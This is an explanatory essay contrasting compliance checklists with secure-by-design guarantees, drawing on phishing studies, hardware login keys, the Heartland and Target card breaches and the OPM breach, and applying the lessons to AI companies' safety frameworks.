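# Compliance checklists and secure-by-design engineering in AI safety commitments

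## What a checklist shows and what a design guarantees

AI safety commitments are promises that companies make about the advanced AI models they build, such as that a model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe or that no one will steal it. The companies back these promises with published policies, test reports and certificates, and since late 2026 with outside audits. Most of the vocabulary comes from information security, the protection of computers and data from attackers, which has half a century of experience with similar promises.

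A compliance checklist is a list of controls, which are individual safeguards that an organisation says it has in place. A control may be technical, such as encryption on every laptop, or procedural, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Somebody checks that each control is present, regardless of how well the controls together protect against an attacker. In secure-by-design engineering, engineers start from a class of failure and build the system so that such failures cannot occur, or are much harder to cause, without relying on each user or operator to act correctly. If they succeed, they can state a design guarantee, which is a property that follows from the system's construction under stated assumptions.

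A checklist and a design both need a threat model, which states what needs protecting, who might attack it and by what means, and what might fail. A lock on the server room helps stop a burglar, but not someone who logs in remotely with a stolen password.

Checklist items and design guarantees also differ in logical form. "We train our staff" is a claim that something exists, so one careful check can settle it. "Nobody can log in with a stolen password" is a claim about every route an attacker might try, so a single overlooked route disproves it, and checking off individual controls cannot prove it.

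### Audits, attestations and certificates

In an audit, an auditor compares an organisation's records, settings and practices with a set of requirements. The result is usually an attestation, a signed statement of what the signer did or found. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, as quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement concerns "specified requirements" and carries no legal guarantee of its own. It is called a declaration if the organisation signs for itself and certification if an outside body signs. Certification can cover products, processes, systems or persons, according to IAF's *What is certification* (2021). The organisation usually chooses and pays the assessor, the outside firm that does the checking.

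A certificate can be accurate and still leave out something the buyer needs to know. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense, in which a task force recommended separate certificates for a design and for each installation. Design certification would establish that a system's safeguards work and that together they protect classified information. Installation certification would establish that the safeguards were present and running at a particular site, and that the site had procedures to match. Two widely used standards that descend from that work, FIPS-140 and Common Criteria, certify only designs, so the buyer of a certified product still has to check that it has been set up properly.

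A certificate may not cover the whole product. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to store encryption keys, passed FIPS-140 at the highest level. But the evaluation left out the banking software that ran on the device, and that software had a flaw that an attacker could use to extract the keys.

### Training, codes and keys

Suppose a company wants to keep thieves out of its staff's accounts. Thieves often use phishing, in which a message leads an employee to a copy of the company's login page and the employee types in a password.

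A company can train its employees to spot phishing emails, and an auditor can check this control in minutes from the list of who has finished the course. At UCSD Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, an average of 83.7% of employees were up to date with the yearly course. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) compared training records with how often more than 19,500 employees clicked on simulated phishing emails over eight months. People who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as people who were overdue. Course dates were not randomly assigned, so this result is only a correlation.

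The same work included a randomised trial of "embedded" training, a lesson that appears as soon as somebody clicks on a simulated phishing link. The control group saw an error page instead. Training lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. The wording of the email mattered far more. Under 3% of recipients in every group fell for a fake Outlook password reset, while about 30% fell for a fake notice about vacation policy. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which is probably a large part of why training helped so little. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier study of 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that embedded lessons did not make staff more resilient and could make them more susceptible.

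Even with a better course, a thief would need only one person to fall for a phishing email. In the median simulation at UCSD Health, 10% of recipients clicked. If a thief writes to 76 people and each independently has a 10% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^76, or 99.97%. The average effect of training would lower the 10% to 8.3%, and the chance of at least one success to 99.86%. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because not everyone who clicks hands over a password.

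One-time codes are a stronger control. After the password, the employee types in a short number from a phone or an app, and the number soon expires. Somebody who has only bought or guessed the password cannot log in. The auditor can tick "multifactor login enabled on all accounts". But NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US government's technical rules for logging in, points out that typing a code by hand does not tie it to a particular session. An attacker can use a fake page to collect both the password and the code, then enter them on the genuine site before the code expires.

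Attackers now do this in bulk. According to Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026), one campaign in April 2026 targeted more than 35,000 users in over 13,000 organisations within three days, relaying logins to capture the tokens that keep a session open. The number of victims is not public. The emails posed as notices from the internal compliance department. The attack also no longer takes much skill. In September, ThaiCERT's *BigBear 2.0 Phishing Service Bypasses Microsoft 365 MFA to Impersonate Account Access* (2026) warned of a ready-made service for it, and researchers had found 5,137 stolen credential records linked to that service.

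With a hardware security key, a safe login no longer depends on the employee recognising a fake site. The key is a small device, often plugged into a USB port, that holds cryptographic secrets and does not release them. During set-up, it creates a secret for one web address, and the site stores a matching public value to check the key's signatures. At each login, the site sends a new random number. The browser passes this to the key with the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the key signs with the secret for that address. A fake site has a different address, even if only by a hyphen, so the key produces nothing a thief could relay to the genuine site to log in. NIST calls this secure-by-design property phishing resistance and defines it as protection "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in.

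There is a good natural comparison from the summer of 2022. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, described how at least 76 of its employees received text messages within a minute, all pointing to a fake login page that also asked for one-time codes. Three employees entered their passwords. The attacker tried the passwords on the real login page and got no further, because every application required a hardware key. At around the same time a very similar attack on Twilio, a communications company, succeeded. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) puts the damage at 209 customers with affected accounts, and the remedies included hardware keys for all employees. (They also included more mandatory training.)

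Cloudflare's login records show attempts that had the correct password but failed at the security key, which is about as direct as evidence of this kind gets. Google, with more than 85,000 employees, told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since it began requiring keys in early 2017. This evidence comes from two companies rather than an experiment, and Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits.

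The guarantee is narrower than "nobody can break in", and its assumptions matter:

- The browser must know which site it is talking to. It relies on web certificates for this, and NIST notes that the usual kind of key is vulnerable if somebody obtains a certificate for an address that isn't theirs. A stricter method, which binds the login to the individual encrypted connection, removes that assumption.
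- The employee's computer must be clean. The fake page of 2022 went on to download remote-control software to anyone who got past the login step. Nobody at Cloudflare did, and the company says that other defences would have stopped the installation, but the keys would not have.
- There must be no other way in. In November 2023 an intruder, probably working for a state, reached the same company's internal wiki, bug database and source code with one access token and three service-account credentials, the kind that software uses to log in to other software. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, explain that these came from an earlier breach at a supplier. The company had meant to replace all of the leaked credentials, and missed four out of thousands because it believed they were unused. Keys, firewall rules and access controls did limit how far the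 intruder got.

An auditor checking a company's use of hardware keys should confirm that no account accepts a weaker login method. Confirming that all staff have a key is not enough, because the company may still accept a texted code from anyone who has mislaid theirs. An attacker could then use a fake login page to get the code.

A checklist can require a design property such as phishing resistance. US government agencies had until the end of fiscal year 2024 to adopt phishing-resistant login exclusively, according to Federal News Network's *NIST SP 800-63-4*, and NIST requires phishing resistance at its highest assurance level. The design also needs checking. NIST advises organisations to use keys that have passed independent security testing, since a buyer cannot see whether a device keeps its secrets in. The 2023 intrusion came through a routine, countable task that somebody had left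 unfinished, and a line-by-line checklist was the right tool for that task.

### What an AI company's safety framework contains

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes what followed. Publication was voluntary at first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. California then required large developers by law to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

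By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The frameworks differ considerably, but most follow the same reasoning. The company starts with threat models, which are plausible paths from a model to a catastrophe. The most common are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. It then uses these to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. One threshold might be the ability to significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. Evaluations then test whether a model is approaching a threshold, typically before release and at intervals during and after training.

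If it is, the company must put safeguards in place. Some protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Others limit what users can get out of the model. These have to withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Governance covers who gives approval, whether a board or outside party provides oversight, and how the policy can be changed.

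METR counted how many of the twelve documents contain each element. All twelve describe safeguards on use, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updates. Nine set capability thresholds. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during evaluation, and that gap seems more serious than it looks because every later step depends on the evaluation. If testers underestimate a model and wrongly place it below a threshold, the company never has to apply the stronger safeguards, even though it has followed every procedure as written.

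The count is also a checklist. It records what the documents contain, and METR says that indexing them does not mean endorsing their substance. An auditor could go further and confirm that a company ran its evaluations on time and that the right committee approved the release. The claim that a determined novice cannot get weapons help from the model has the other logical form, because it covers everything the novice might try.

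### Four questions to ask of a safety promise

The same questions apply to a login system and an AI model, but the answers can differ sharply even when their compliance paperwork looks similar.

1. *What property does the organisation claim, and against whom?* For hardware keys the answer fits in a sentence: a fake site gets nothing that it can log in with. Companies' claims about AI models are often softer. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and how much is sufficient is a matter of judgement.

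2. *Does the property survive human error and an attacker who adapts?* Training fails the first half of this, since somebody always clicks. One-time codes held up until attackers learned to relay them. The keys of 2022 survived three mistakes by staff and an attacker who had prepared for codes.

3. *Who checks, with what access, and who pays?* The US National Security Agency, which had to protect the secrets itself, carried out the early government evaluations of computer systems. Under FIPS-140 and Common Criteria the vendor selects and pays a commercial laboratory, and so has a reason to prefer one that asks fewer questions. A government body issues the actual certificate as a counterweight, but Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business over them.

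4. *What happens when the check fails?* An assessor may find a fault, and then it matters whether anyone has to stop selling or fix something. An assessor may also miss one. Governments can withdraw a laboratory's licence for poor work, yet in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which one had. Among the twelve AI frameworks, METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine and for halting its development in eight.

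## Payment card security: certified companies that were breached

Companies that handle card payments have had to pass security checks under the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) for two decades, so there is a long public record of the results. Thieves have still stolen card numbers in bulk from companies that had recently passed, including the payment processor Heartland in 2008 and the retailer Target in 2013. Visa said that breached companies had let their compliance slip. Heartland's chief executive replied that his company had complied in full, and that compliance was only a minimum.

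### How the card standard works

Visa led the programme behind the first version, in 2004. Two years later Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which has maintained the standard ever since. US federal law does not require compliance, but the card networks do. Under Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), every company that stores, processes or transmits card data must still meet all of the requirements. In short form, there are twelve:

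1. Put firewalls around the systems that hold card data.
2. Change the default passwords and settings that equipment arrives with.
3. Protect stored card data.
4. Encrypt card data sent over open, public networks.
5. Run anti-malware software and keep it up to date.
6. Build and maintain secure software, and install security patches.
7. Give access to card data only to people whose jobs need it.
8. Identify and authenticate everybody who logs in.
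9. Restrict physical access to card data.
10. Log and monitor access.
11. Test security regularly.
12. Maintain a security policy for staff.

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) counts 79 narrower items under these headings. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues) breaks them down further into 851 individual controls.

The checks a merchant (any business that takes cards) faces depend on its size. Every merchant fills in a questionnaire and buys a quarterly remote scan of its systems. Only merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year always need an on-site audit. Those with 1 to 6 million may need one, depending on the card network or bank, and smaller merchants, including most online shops, don't. The most comprehensive questionnaire has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues found that an outside scanner could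 automatically verify the answers to only 31. They also found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely.

Merchants choose and pay the firms that check them, picking from lists that the Council approves. A year of scans cost between $250 and $2,995 from the approved vendors whose prices the researchers obtained. Complying with the whole standard costs far more. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) cites a forecast that the largest merchants would each spend almost $3 million on compliance in 2008.

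Companies that fail to comply face fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month until they fix the problem, according to an assessor whom Stevens and colleagues consulted. After a breach, they may also lose the right to accept cards. Formally, Visa penalises the bank that connects the company to its network, and the bank may then try to recover the money from the company.

### Heartland, 2008

Heartland Payment Systems carried card details from shops' tills to the card networks. It served about 169,000 small and mid-sized merchants at the end of 2008. According to its *Form 10-K*, an annual report to US regulators, an outside assessor had confirmed its compliance every year since the standard was introduced, most recently in April 2008.

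The thieves got in through a web form whose code was about eight years old and vulnerable to SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written form inserts whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL command, so an attacker can type SQL instead of a name and the database will run it.

Accounts differ on when the attack happened. Prosecutors at the U.S. Department of Justice dated it to about 26 December 2007. Heartland's insurers dated it to 24 July 2007 in a later complaint, described in Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*. By either account, the intruders were already inside the corporate network when the assessor confirmed Heartland's compliance in April.

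The payment system ran on a separate network, and the intruders spent almost six months reaching it while evading several anti-virus products. According to the insurers' complaint, they planted the malware, a "sniffer" that records data as it passes, on 14 May 2008. In late October, Visa told Heartland that cards were being used fraudulently soon after Heartland had processed legitimate purchases on them. Heartland's staff and several forensic firms searched for the malware and found it on 13 January 2009. The intruders had taken about 130 million card numbers.

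Requirement 6 calls for software without SQL injection flaws, so it covered the flaw the attackers used to get in. The assessors repeatedly missed that flaw, possibly because the form was on the corporate network, outside the part of the company that handled cards. Robert Carr, the chief executive, later urged companies to give auditors a wider scope.

The sniffer could read card data because it crossed Heartland's own network unencrypted. The rules allowed this, since requirement 4 mandates encryption only on public networks. Full compliance would have fixed the vulnerability in the web form, but an attacker who found another way in could still have read the same card numbers.

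After the breach, Heartland turned to a design fix, end-to-end encryption. The shop's terminal encrypts the card number as the card is swiped, inside a tamper-resistant module. The number stays encrypted on the shop's network, on the line to Heartland and in Heartland's storage. A sealed device that holds the keys decrypts it only when Heartland has to pass it to a card network. A sniffer anywhere between the terminal and that device would capture nothing usable.

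As with hardware login keys, the guarantee depends on assumptions. It holds only if nobody has tampered with the terminal and the keys stay inside the sealed device. The IBM 4758, whose banking software could leak keys, was such a device. Protecting the last leg, from Heartland to the networks, also required the networks' cooperation, which Heartland was still seeking when Cheney wrote. Carr acknowledged that the scheme would do nothing about counterfeit cards. The new terminals cost merchants $300 to $500 each, and Carr hoped merchants would recover some of that through lighter compliance checks.

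Retailers proposed a different design in 2009, when their representative told Congress that card companies should stop requiring merchants to store card data (InternetRetailing, *US retailers call for changes to PCI standards*). That would leave less to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the Heartland thieves, who copied card numbers in transit.

Heartland Payment Systems recorded $128.9 million in pre-tax costs from the breach for 2009 alone. Nearly a decade after the breach, two insurers sued Heartland's assessor, Trustwave, for the $30 million they had paid Heartland. Trustwave argued in its defence, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach*, that an assessment "in no way guarantees" that a company has not been or cannot be breached. This was apparently stated in the contract. It fairly describes what an audit can establish, but companies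 present their certificates to customers rather differently.

### Target, 2013

Target's attackers stole a password from a contractor. Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration firm in Pennsylvania, had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives this sequence:

- **September 2013.** An assessor certifies Target as compliant. At around this time, attackers send Fazio emails carrying malware and steal its login details.
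- **12 November.** The attackers enter Target's network.
- **15 to 28 November.** They try out their malware on a small number of tills.
- **30 November.** Most of the tills now have the malware. The attackers install a second program on a Target server to send the data out, and Target's intrusion detection system raises urgent alerts.
- **2 December.** Card data begins to leave, and an updated version of the second program sets off more alerts. Nobody acts on them.
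- **12 December.** The Department of Justice tells Target about the breach.
- **19 December.** Target announces that the theft exposed 40 million card accounts. Three weeks later it adds that the thieves also took personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The Senate staff worked from press reports and expert analyses, before Target had finished its own forensic examination. It remains unclear how the attackers got from the billing system to the tills, but they may have used a default account in IT management software.

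Several requirements were relevant to this route but didn't block it. The standard required a second login factor, such as a one-time code, for remote access to payment networks. But the billing system Fazio used was technically separate from the tills, so the rule didn't apply there. Target reportedly seldom asked low-level contractors for a second factor. If the attackers did use a default account, requirement 2 covered that step. Requirement 11 includes monitoring critical system files for changes, which might have revealed the malware on the tills.

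Target also had working malware detection software, and an auditor who checked for it would have found an expensive and apparently effective product. The failure was in how staff handled the alerts, which may have been so frequent that they looked like false alarms. An auditor would find it hard to test for that without staging an attack.

The malware on the tills was a "RAM scraper", which copied each card number while it was briefly readable in the till's memory, before the till sent it on. One security executive called the malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting". Encryption inside the card reader, as in Heartland's design, would probably have defeated it, because the till's memory would never have held a readable number. The attackers would then have had to break into the readers.

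Target told investors that its assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant. That statement is accurate, but it leaves out the contractor's login, where the attack began. At both companies, the attackers entered through a part of the network that was less important under the card rules, then moved from there to the systems that handled card data.

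### Weak scans and gaps in the standard

Two famous breaches aren't enough to judge how well the certification process usually works, but Rahaman and colleagues tested it directly. They built a working online shop and planted 35 security flaws in it, ranging from expired encryption certificates to passwords stored as plain text. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the Council's rules would require a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 before passing.

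The researchers then hired six commercial scanning services, four of them on the Council's approved list. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw present. The researchers fixed only what that service required, ordered another scan, and repeated this until the shop passed. The remaining flaws show how insecure a certified shop can be.

All six services certified a shop with serious flaws. The best one detected 21 of the 29 flaws and left seven in the certified version. The others each passed a shop with at least 15 remaining. None detected either of the SQL injection flaws that the researchers had put in the customer and administrator login pages. Thieves had used the same technique on Heartland more than a decade earlier. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, but four certified the shop in that state, although the Council's guidelines call for an automatic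 failure.

SQL injection is hard to find from outside, and four general website scanners did little better. Difficulty of detection doesn't explain the case of the open database, because the scanners had found it. Rahaman and colleagues point to vendors' incentive to be lenient, since a stricter vendor may lose customers who are tired of failing. They think the problem is fixable because the Council approves every vendor and can remove the bad ones. The Council told them that it routinely does so and keeps changing its own test sites so vendors can't learn the answers.

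For the second part of the study, the researchers scanned 1,203 real shops with a gentler tool that ran 17 tests. They found at least one must-fix flaw in 86% of the shops, and two or more in 43%. The most common must-fix flaw, found on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. Thieves can exploit this only if they first tamper with a script, so the totals sound worse than they are. More serious flaws were rarer, with 14% of sites sending sensitive information without encryption and 5% leaving a database port open to the internet. The researchers assumed that the shops had passed their scans, since banks require it, but did not check each one.

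Even a perfect scanner would only enforce the standard as written, so Stevens and colleagues asked what could go wrong at a company that complied with every line. Six researchers went through three US standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, PCI DSS, and part of the rules for the electric grid. At least three people read each standard, and they discarded any problem they did not all agree on. That left 148 problems: 81 in the tax rules, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid rules.

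Some of the problems in the card standard would have been familiar to Heartland and Target:

- The safeguards applied only to the part of the network that held card data. A company could leave everything next to it unprotected and pass.
- Companies had to fix the weaknesses that a penetration test (a simulated attack) turned up, but had no deadline for doing so.
- Protection against malware relied on anti-virus software alone.
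- Some extra audit checks applied only if a company had a particular safeguard, such as automated monitoring. A company could avoid the checks by not installing it.

The researchers then asked four outside experts about 49 of the problems, including most of the serious ones. The experts confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The card expert, who worked for a member of the Council, confirmed 18 out of 20. But the grid expert confirmed only one out of nine and called seven plausible, explaining that other documents in the same family fill many of the gaps. Each of these two standards had only one expert, so the percentages don't mean much. The 148 problems are also weaknesses in documents, and some may never have contributed to a breach.

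All four experts had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist. NIST, the US standards agency, says such programmes were never meant to be used this way, and doing so can backfire. For example, the tax rules required staff to change passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down, so agencies that complied had to follow a worse practice than they might have chosen themselves. Standards can also improve, and the Council told the researchers that version 4 of the card standard would extend its rules from the card segment to the entire network.

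### Visa's reply

Visa maintained that the breached companies had not really been compliant. In March 2009 Ellen Richey, its chief enterprise risk officer, said that "no compromised entity has yet been found to be in compliance" at the time of a breach, according to CU Times' *Visa Security Executive Reaffirms Support of Data* (2009). In a statement that Dissent (2009) reproduced in *Pointer*, Visa based this claim on forensic reviews of past breaches. Computerworld's *Visa post-breach criticism PCI standard misplaced* reported that Richey also said Heartland would have avoided its breach if it had been vigilant about compliance.

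This has some merit, because an audit describes a company at one moment, and companies do let their compliance lapse afterwards. The assessor who spoke to Stevens and colleagues said companies often delay repairs, then put one or two people on them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Visa's investigation of Heartland found eight violations, despite Trustwave's clean reports.

But Visa could have made the same statement, truthfully, even if compliance had no effect on breaches.

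Part of the problem is that some requirements describe outcomes. If a company's software must be free of SQL injection flaws, a successful SQL injection proves the company was not compliant, so Visa's statement is true by definition for breaches of this kind.

The length of the list matters too. Suppose there are 200 controls, and that each has an independent 1% chance of having lapsed on a given day. The chance that all 200 are in order is 0.99^200, or about 13%. An investigator who looked hard enough would find a violation at 87% of companies, breached or not. (Real lapses tend to cluster in badly run companies, so the true figure would be lower.)

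Visa also gave no comparison with companies that had avoided a breach. Of the 1,203 shops that Rahaman and colleagues scanned, 86% would have failed on an outside scan alone. If thieves had picked victims at random from these shops, investigators would have found most victims non-compliant.

Under Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, Visa may waive its penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before and during the breach. The investigator's finding therefore helps decide who pays, and Visa approved the firms that investigated. This doesn't show that any investigator slanted a report, but Visa had a financial interest in the claim, so it needs better evidence than Visa's own summary.

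A proper test would use assessors who didn't know which companies had been breached, and compare how often they found violations at breached and unbreached companies. Without such a test, Heartland and Visa could each keep their position indefinitely. *Heartland breach shows why compliance is not enough* (Vijayan, 2010) reports that Carr still insisted Heartland had every required control in place.

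The dispute hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to trust a certificate, because customers couldn't have known about the eight violations either way. Either the violations existed in April 2008 and the assessor missed them, or they appeared within a few months of the audit. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009, about two months after the breach became public. Heartland was back on the list from 4 May, according to Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009).

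### Does certification reduce breaches?

*Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (CU Times, 2009) reports that Yvette Clarke, who chaired a congressional hearing on the card standard in March 2009, said the standard was not worthless but was not enough to keep a company secure. She was surely right, but that leaves open how much the standard helps. We can't work that out from lists of certified companies that were breached, as some invented figures show.

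Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 companies hold a certificate, and that in one year thieves breach 2% of the certified companies and 6% of the others. Certified companies then face a third of the risk, but they make up 18 of the 24 victims, or 75%, because there are so many more of them. People who read about these breaches in the news might wrongly conclude that certification is useless.

The lower rate doesn't prove that certification works, either. Suppose certification has no effect, and the risk of a breach is 1% for well-run companies and 6% for badly run ones. Say 720 of the certified companies are well run and 180 are badly run, while all 100 uncertified companies are badly run. The expected number of breaches is then 7.2 + 10.8 = 18 among the certified companies and 6 among the rest, the same as before. Researchers call this a selection effect, because companies that were safer to begin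 with are more likely to get certified.

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, has a much shorter checklist, covering five areas such as firewalls and security updates. The government has said that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls are sensible and probably account for some of the difference. But the figure is hard to interpret because many organisations choose whether to apply, and one that applies is likely to have somebody competent looking after its computers already.

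Research on US hospitals has dealt with selection more carefully. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which include protecting patients' data, with similar hospitals that had not attested. It then compared how breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. The study found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders.

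This design removes the effect of stable differences between hospitals, but not of changes that coincide with the attestation, such as the arrival of a new security chief who would have improved security anyway. The early rise in accidents could also reflect better detection. This is a problem for every study that counts reported breaches, because a company that starts monitoring its network properly may report more of them for a while.

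The best-known figures on payment card security come from Verizon, which both assesses companies and investigates breaches. Its 2015 report on PCI compliance stated that none of the breached companies its investigators had examined over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach. By comparison, about one in five companies passed an interim assessment, made between annual certifications, a baseline that Visa's statement lacked. The difference suggests that compliant companies are breached less often, but the two groups were not tested in the same way. Investigators of a breach already know that something went wrong and have good reason to keep looking until they find it.

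The scans by Rahaman and colleagues give another hint that checks can work when enforced. Two of the planted flaws, a default database password and web folders that anyone could browse, were gone from every version of the test shop that obtained a certificate, and none of the 1,203 real shops had either flaw. By contrast, only one of the six services objected to the unchecked scripts, which 63% of the real shops had. Safe default settings in modern web software could also explain part of this pattern.

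## US government systems: the personnel records breach and the Microsoft cloud breach

AI companies most fear attackers who work for a foreign government, because these attackers have time, money and a use for a stolen model. Such attackers have already breached US government systems. In 2014 and 2015, intruders copied background-check records on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM had not installed required controls, despite years of warnings from its auditors. In 2023, a group with ties to China read the email of senior American officials on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's government cloud had official approval, but the attackers got in through a weakness in the design of its login system.

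### How the government approves a system

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) requires each agency to protect its own systems and any that contractors run for it. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) describes the yearly process. The agency reviews its own security, and its inspector general, an independent watchdog within the agency, evaluates it separately. The results go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reports to Congress.

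Each system also needs an authorisation before it may run. NIST sets out six steps:

1. Categorise the system and the information it holds.
2. Select controls to match.
3. Put them in place.
4. Assess whether they work.
5. Have an official decide whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system.
6. Keep monitoring.

An authorisation is a management decision as well as the result of a check. An official who knows about a weakness may still sign the authorisation, and the agency then tracks the repair on a list. At OPM, an authorisation lasted three years.

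Agencies that rent the same cloud service would repeat the same work if each assessed it from scratch. OMB set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in December 2011 to standardise these assessments, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that studied major hacks. FedRAMP takes many of its controls from the NIST catalogue that agencies use for their own systems. As with the card industry's PCI DSS, the companies under assessment pay the assessors. Creative Collaboration's *Federal cyber experts called Microsoft’s cloud a “pile of shit,” approved it* (2026), a repost of a ProPublica investigation, adds that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews of their own. Some proposals would now extend FedRAMP to AI developers.

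### What OPM's auditors had reported

The inspector general's office published its 2014 audit that November, seven months before OPM told the public about the breach. These were some of the results:

| What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff and contractors who had completed security awareness training | over 99% |
| Workstations that required an identity card to join the network | over 95% |
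| Major systems with adequately tested controls that year | 37 of 47 |
| Major systems with a valid authorisation | 36 of 47 |
| Major systems with no repairs more than 120 days overdue | 9 of 47 |
| Major systems that required an identity card to log in | 0 of 47 |

OPM did best on training, the control that made little difference to phishing at UCSD Health, and worst on identity cards. OMB had told agencies to require the cards on all systems by the start of fiscal year 2012. Like a hardware security key, the card stops a thief who has only a password. OPM employees usually needed a card to get onto the network, but none of the major applications on it required one.

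The auditors checked how OPM used its security tools as well as whether it had them. OPM staff told the auditors that they scanned every server for vulnerabilities once a month. OPM did run scans, but Esser (2015) told Congress in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* that some failed because the tools lacked the right login details, and that some servers were not scanned. OPM also had no accurate list of its servers and databases, so it could not have known which ones it had missed.

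Of the 21 OPM systems due for authorisation in fiscal year 2014, 11 missed the deadline and kept running. Two of the 11 hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM operated itself. Another two belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. One, a tool for tracking audit recommendations, belonged partly to the inspector general.

The auditors had already reported a serious weakness in OPM's security policies in 2007 and another in its system authorisations in 2010. Authorisations had improved enough by 2012 for the auditors to drop that finding, but the problem later returned. Esser thought one cause was that managers faced no consequences for running a system without authorisation. The auditors recommended that OPM's director consider shutting such systems down, but OPM shut none down. Its technology office agreed that authorisations should be current but disputed that the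 lapses amounted to a "material weakness", the auditors' most serious category.

Unlike the card industry's assessors, the inspector general had no customers to lose and issued blunt audits, but nobody had to act on them.

### Would compliance have stopped the theft?

Krebs on Security (2016) summarises a House of Representatives committee's investigation of the attack. In March 2014, a government response team warned OPM that data was leaving its network, and OPM watched the intruder for two months to learn more. On 7 May, a second intruder logged in with credentials from KeyPoint, a background investigation contractor, and installed a backdoor. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May but didn't notice the second, who took background investigation files in July and August, personnel records in December and, starting in late March 2015, fingerprints. OPM found the first sign of the second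 intruder on 15 April 2015.

The background files covered 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million non-applicants, mostly applicants' spouses and partners. The personnel records covered 4.2 million. Rep. Wittman's office's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* (2015) puts the overlap at 3.6 million, which makes 22.1 million people in total. OPM first counted 1.1 million people with stolen fingerprints, then raised this to 5.6 million after finding more archived records (Schumach, 2015, *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident*). Some of the files described mental health treatment, drug use and debts, details that can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a stolen card number. GovLoop reported that the Director of National Intelligence named China as the leading suspect.

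*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority, called the breach preventable. It concluded that two-factor login for remote connections, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have kept the intruder from getting back in. The Democrats rejected at least parts of the report, according to Robinson's *The final word on the OPM breach?* (2016). But the point about login seems sound, since the second intruder used a contractor's credentials and a password alone should not have been enough.

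Two details complicate this. According to the 2014 audit, OPM's remote connection already required a card, so perhaps the rule didn't yet cover every contractor. And the cards would have helped most before 7 May 2014, because an intruder with a working backdoor may no longer need to log in.

The missing authorisations probably mattered less than the missing cards. The 11 systems were due for reauthorisation at various points in the fiscal year that ended in September 2014, so some may still have been authorised when the second intruder arrived. The inspector general's office later acknowledged, as quoted in FedScoop's *Audit*, that a system without authorisation is not necessarily insecure but is much more likely to contain undiscovered weaknesses. Shutting the systems down in November 2014 might have prevented the theft of the fingerprints, but the background files had already been stolen.

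OPM's record of authorising its systems got worse after the breach. It paused authorisations while it modernised its network, and the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for 2015 found that up to 23 major systems had no valid authorisation. OPM soon scrapped the modernisation project.

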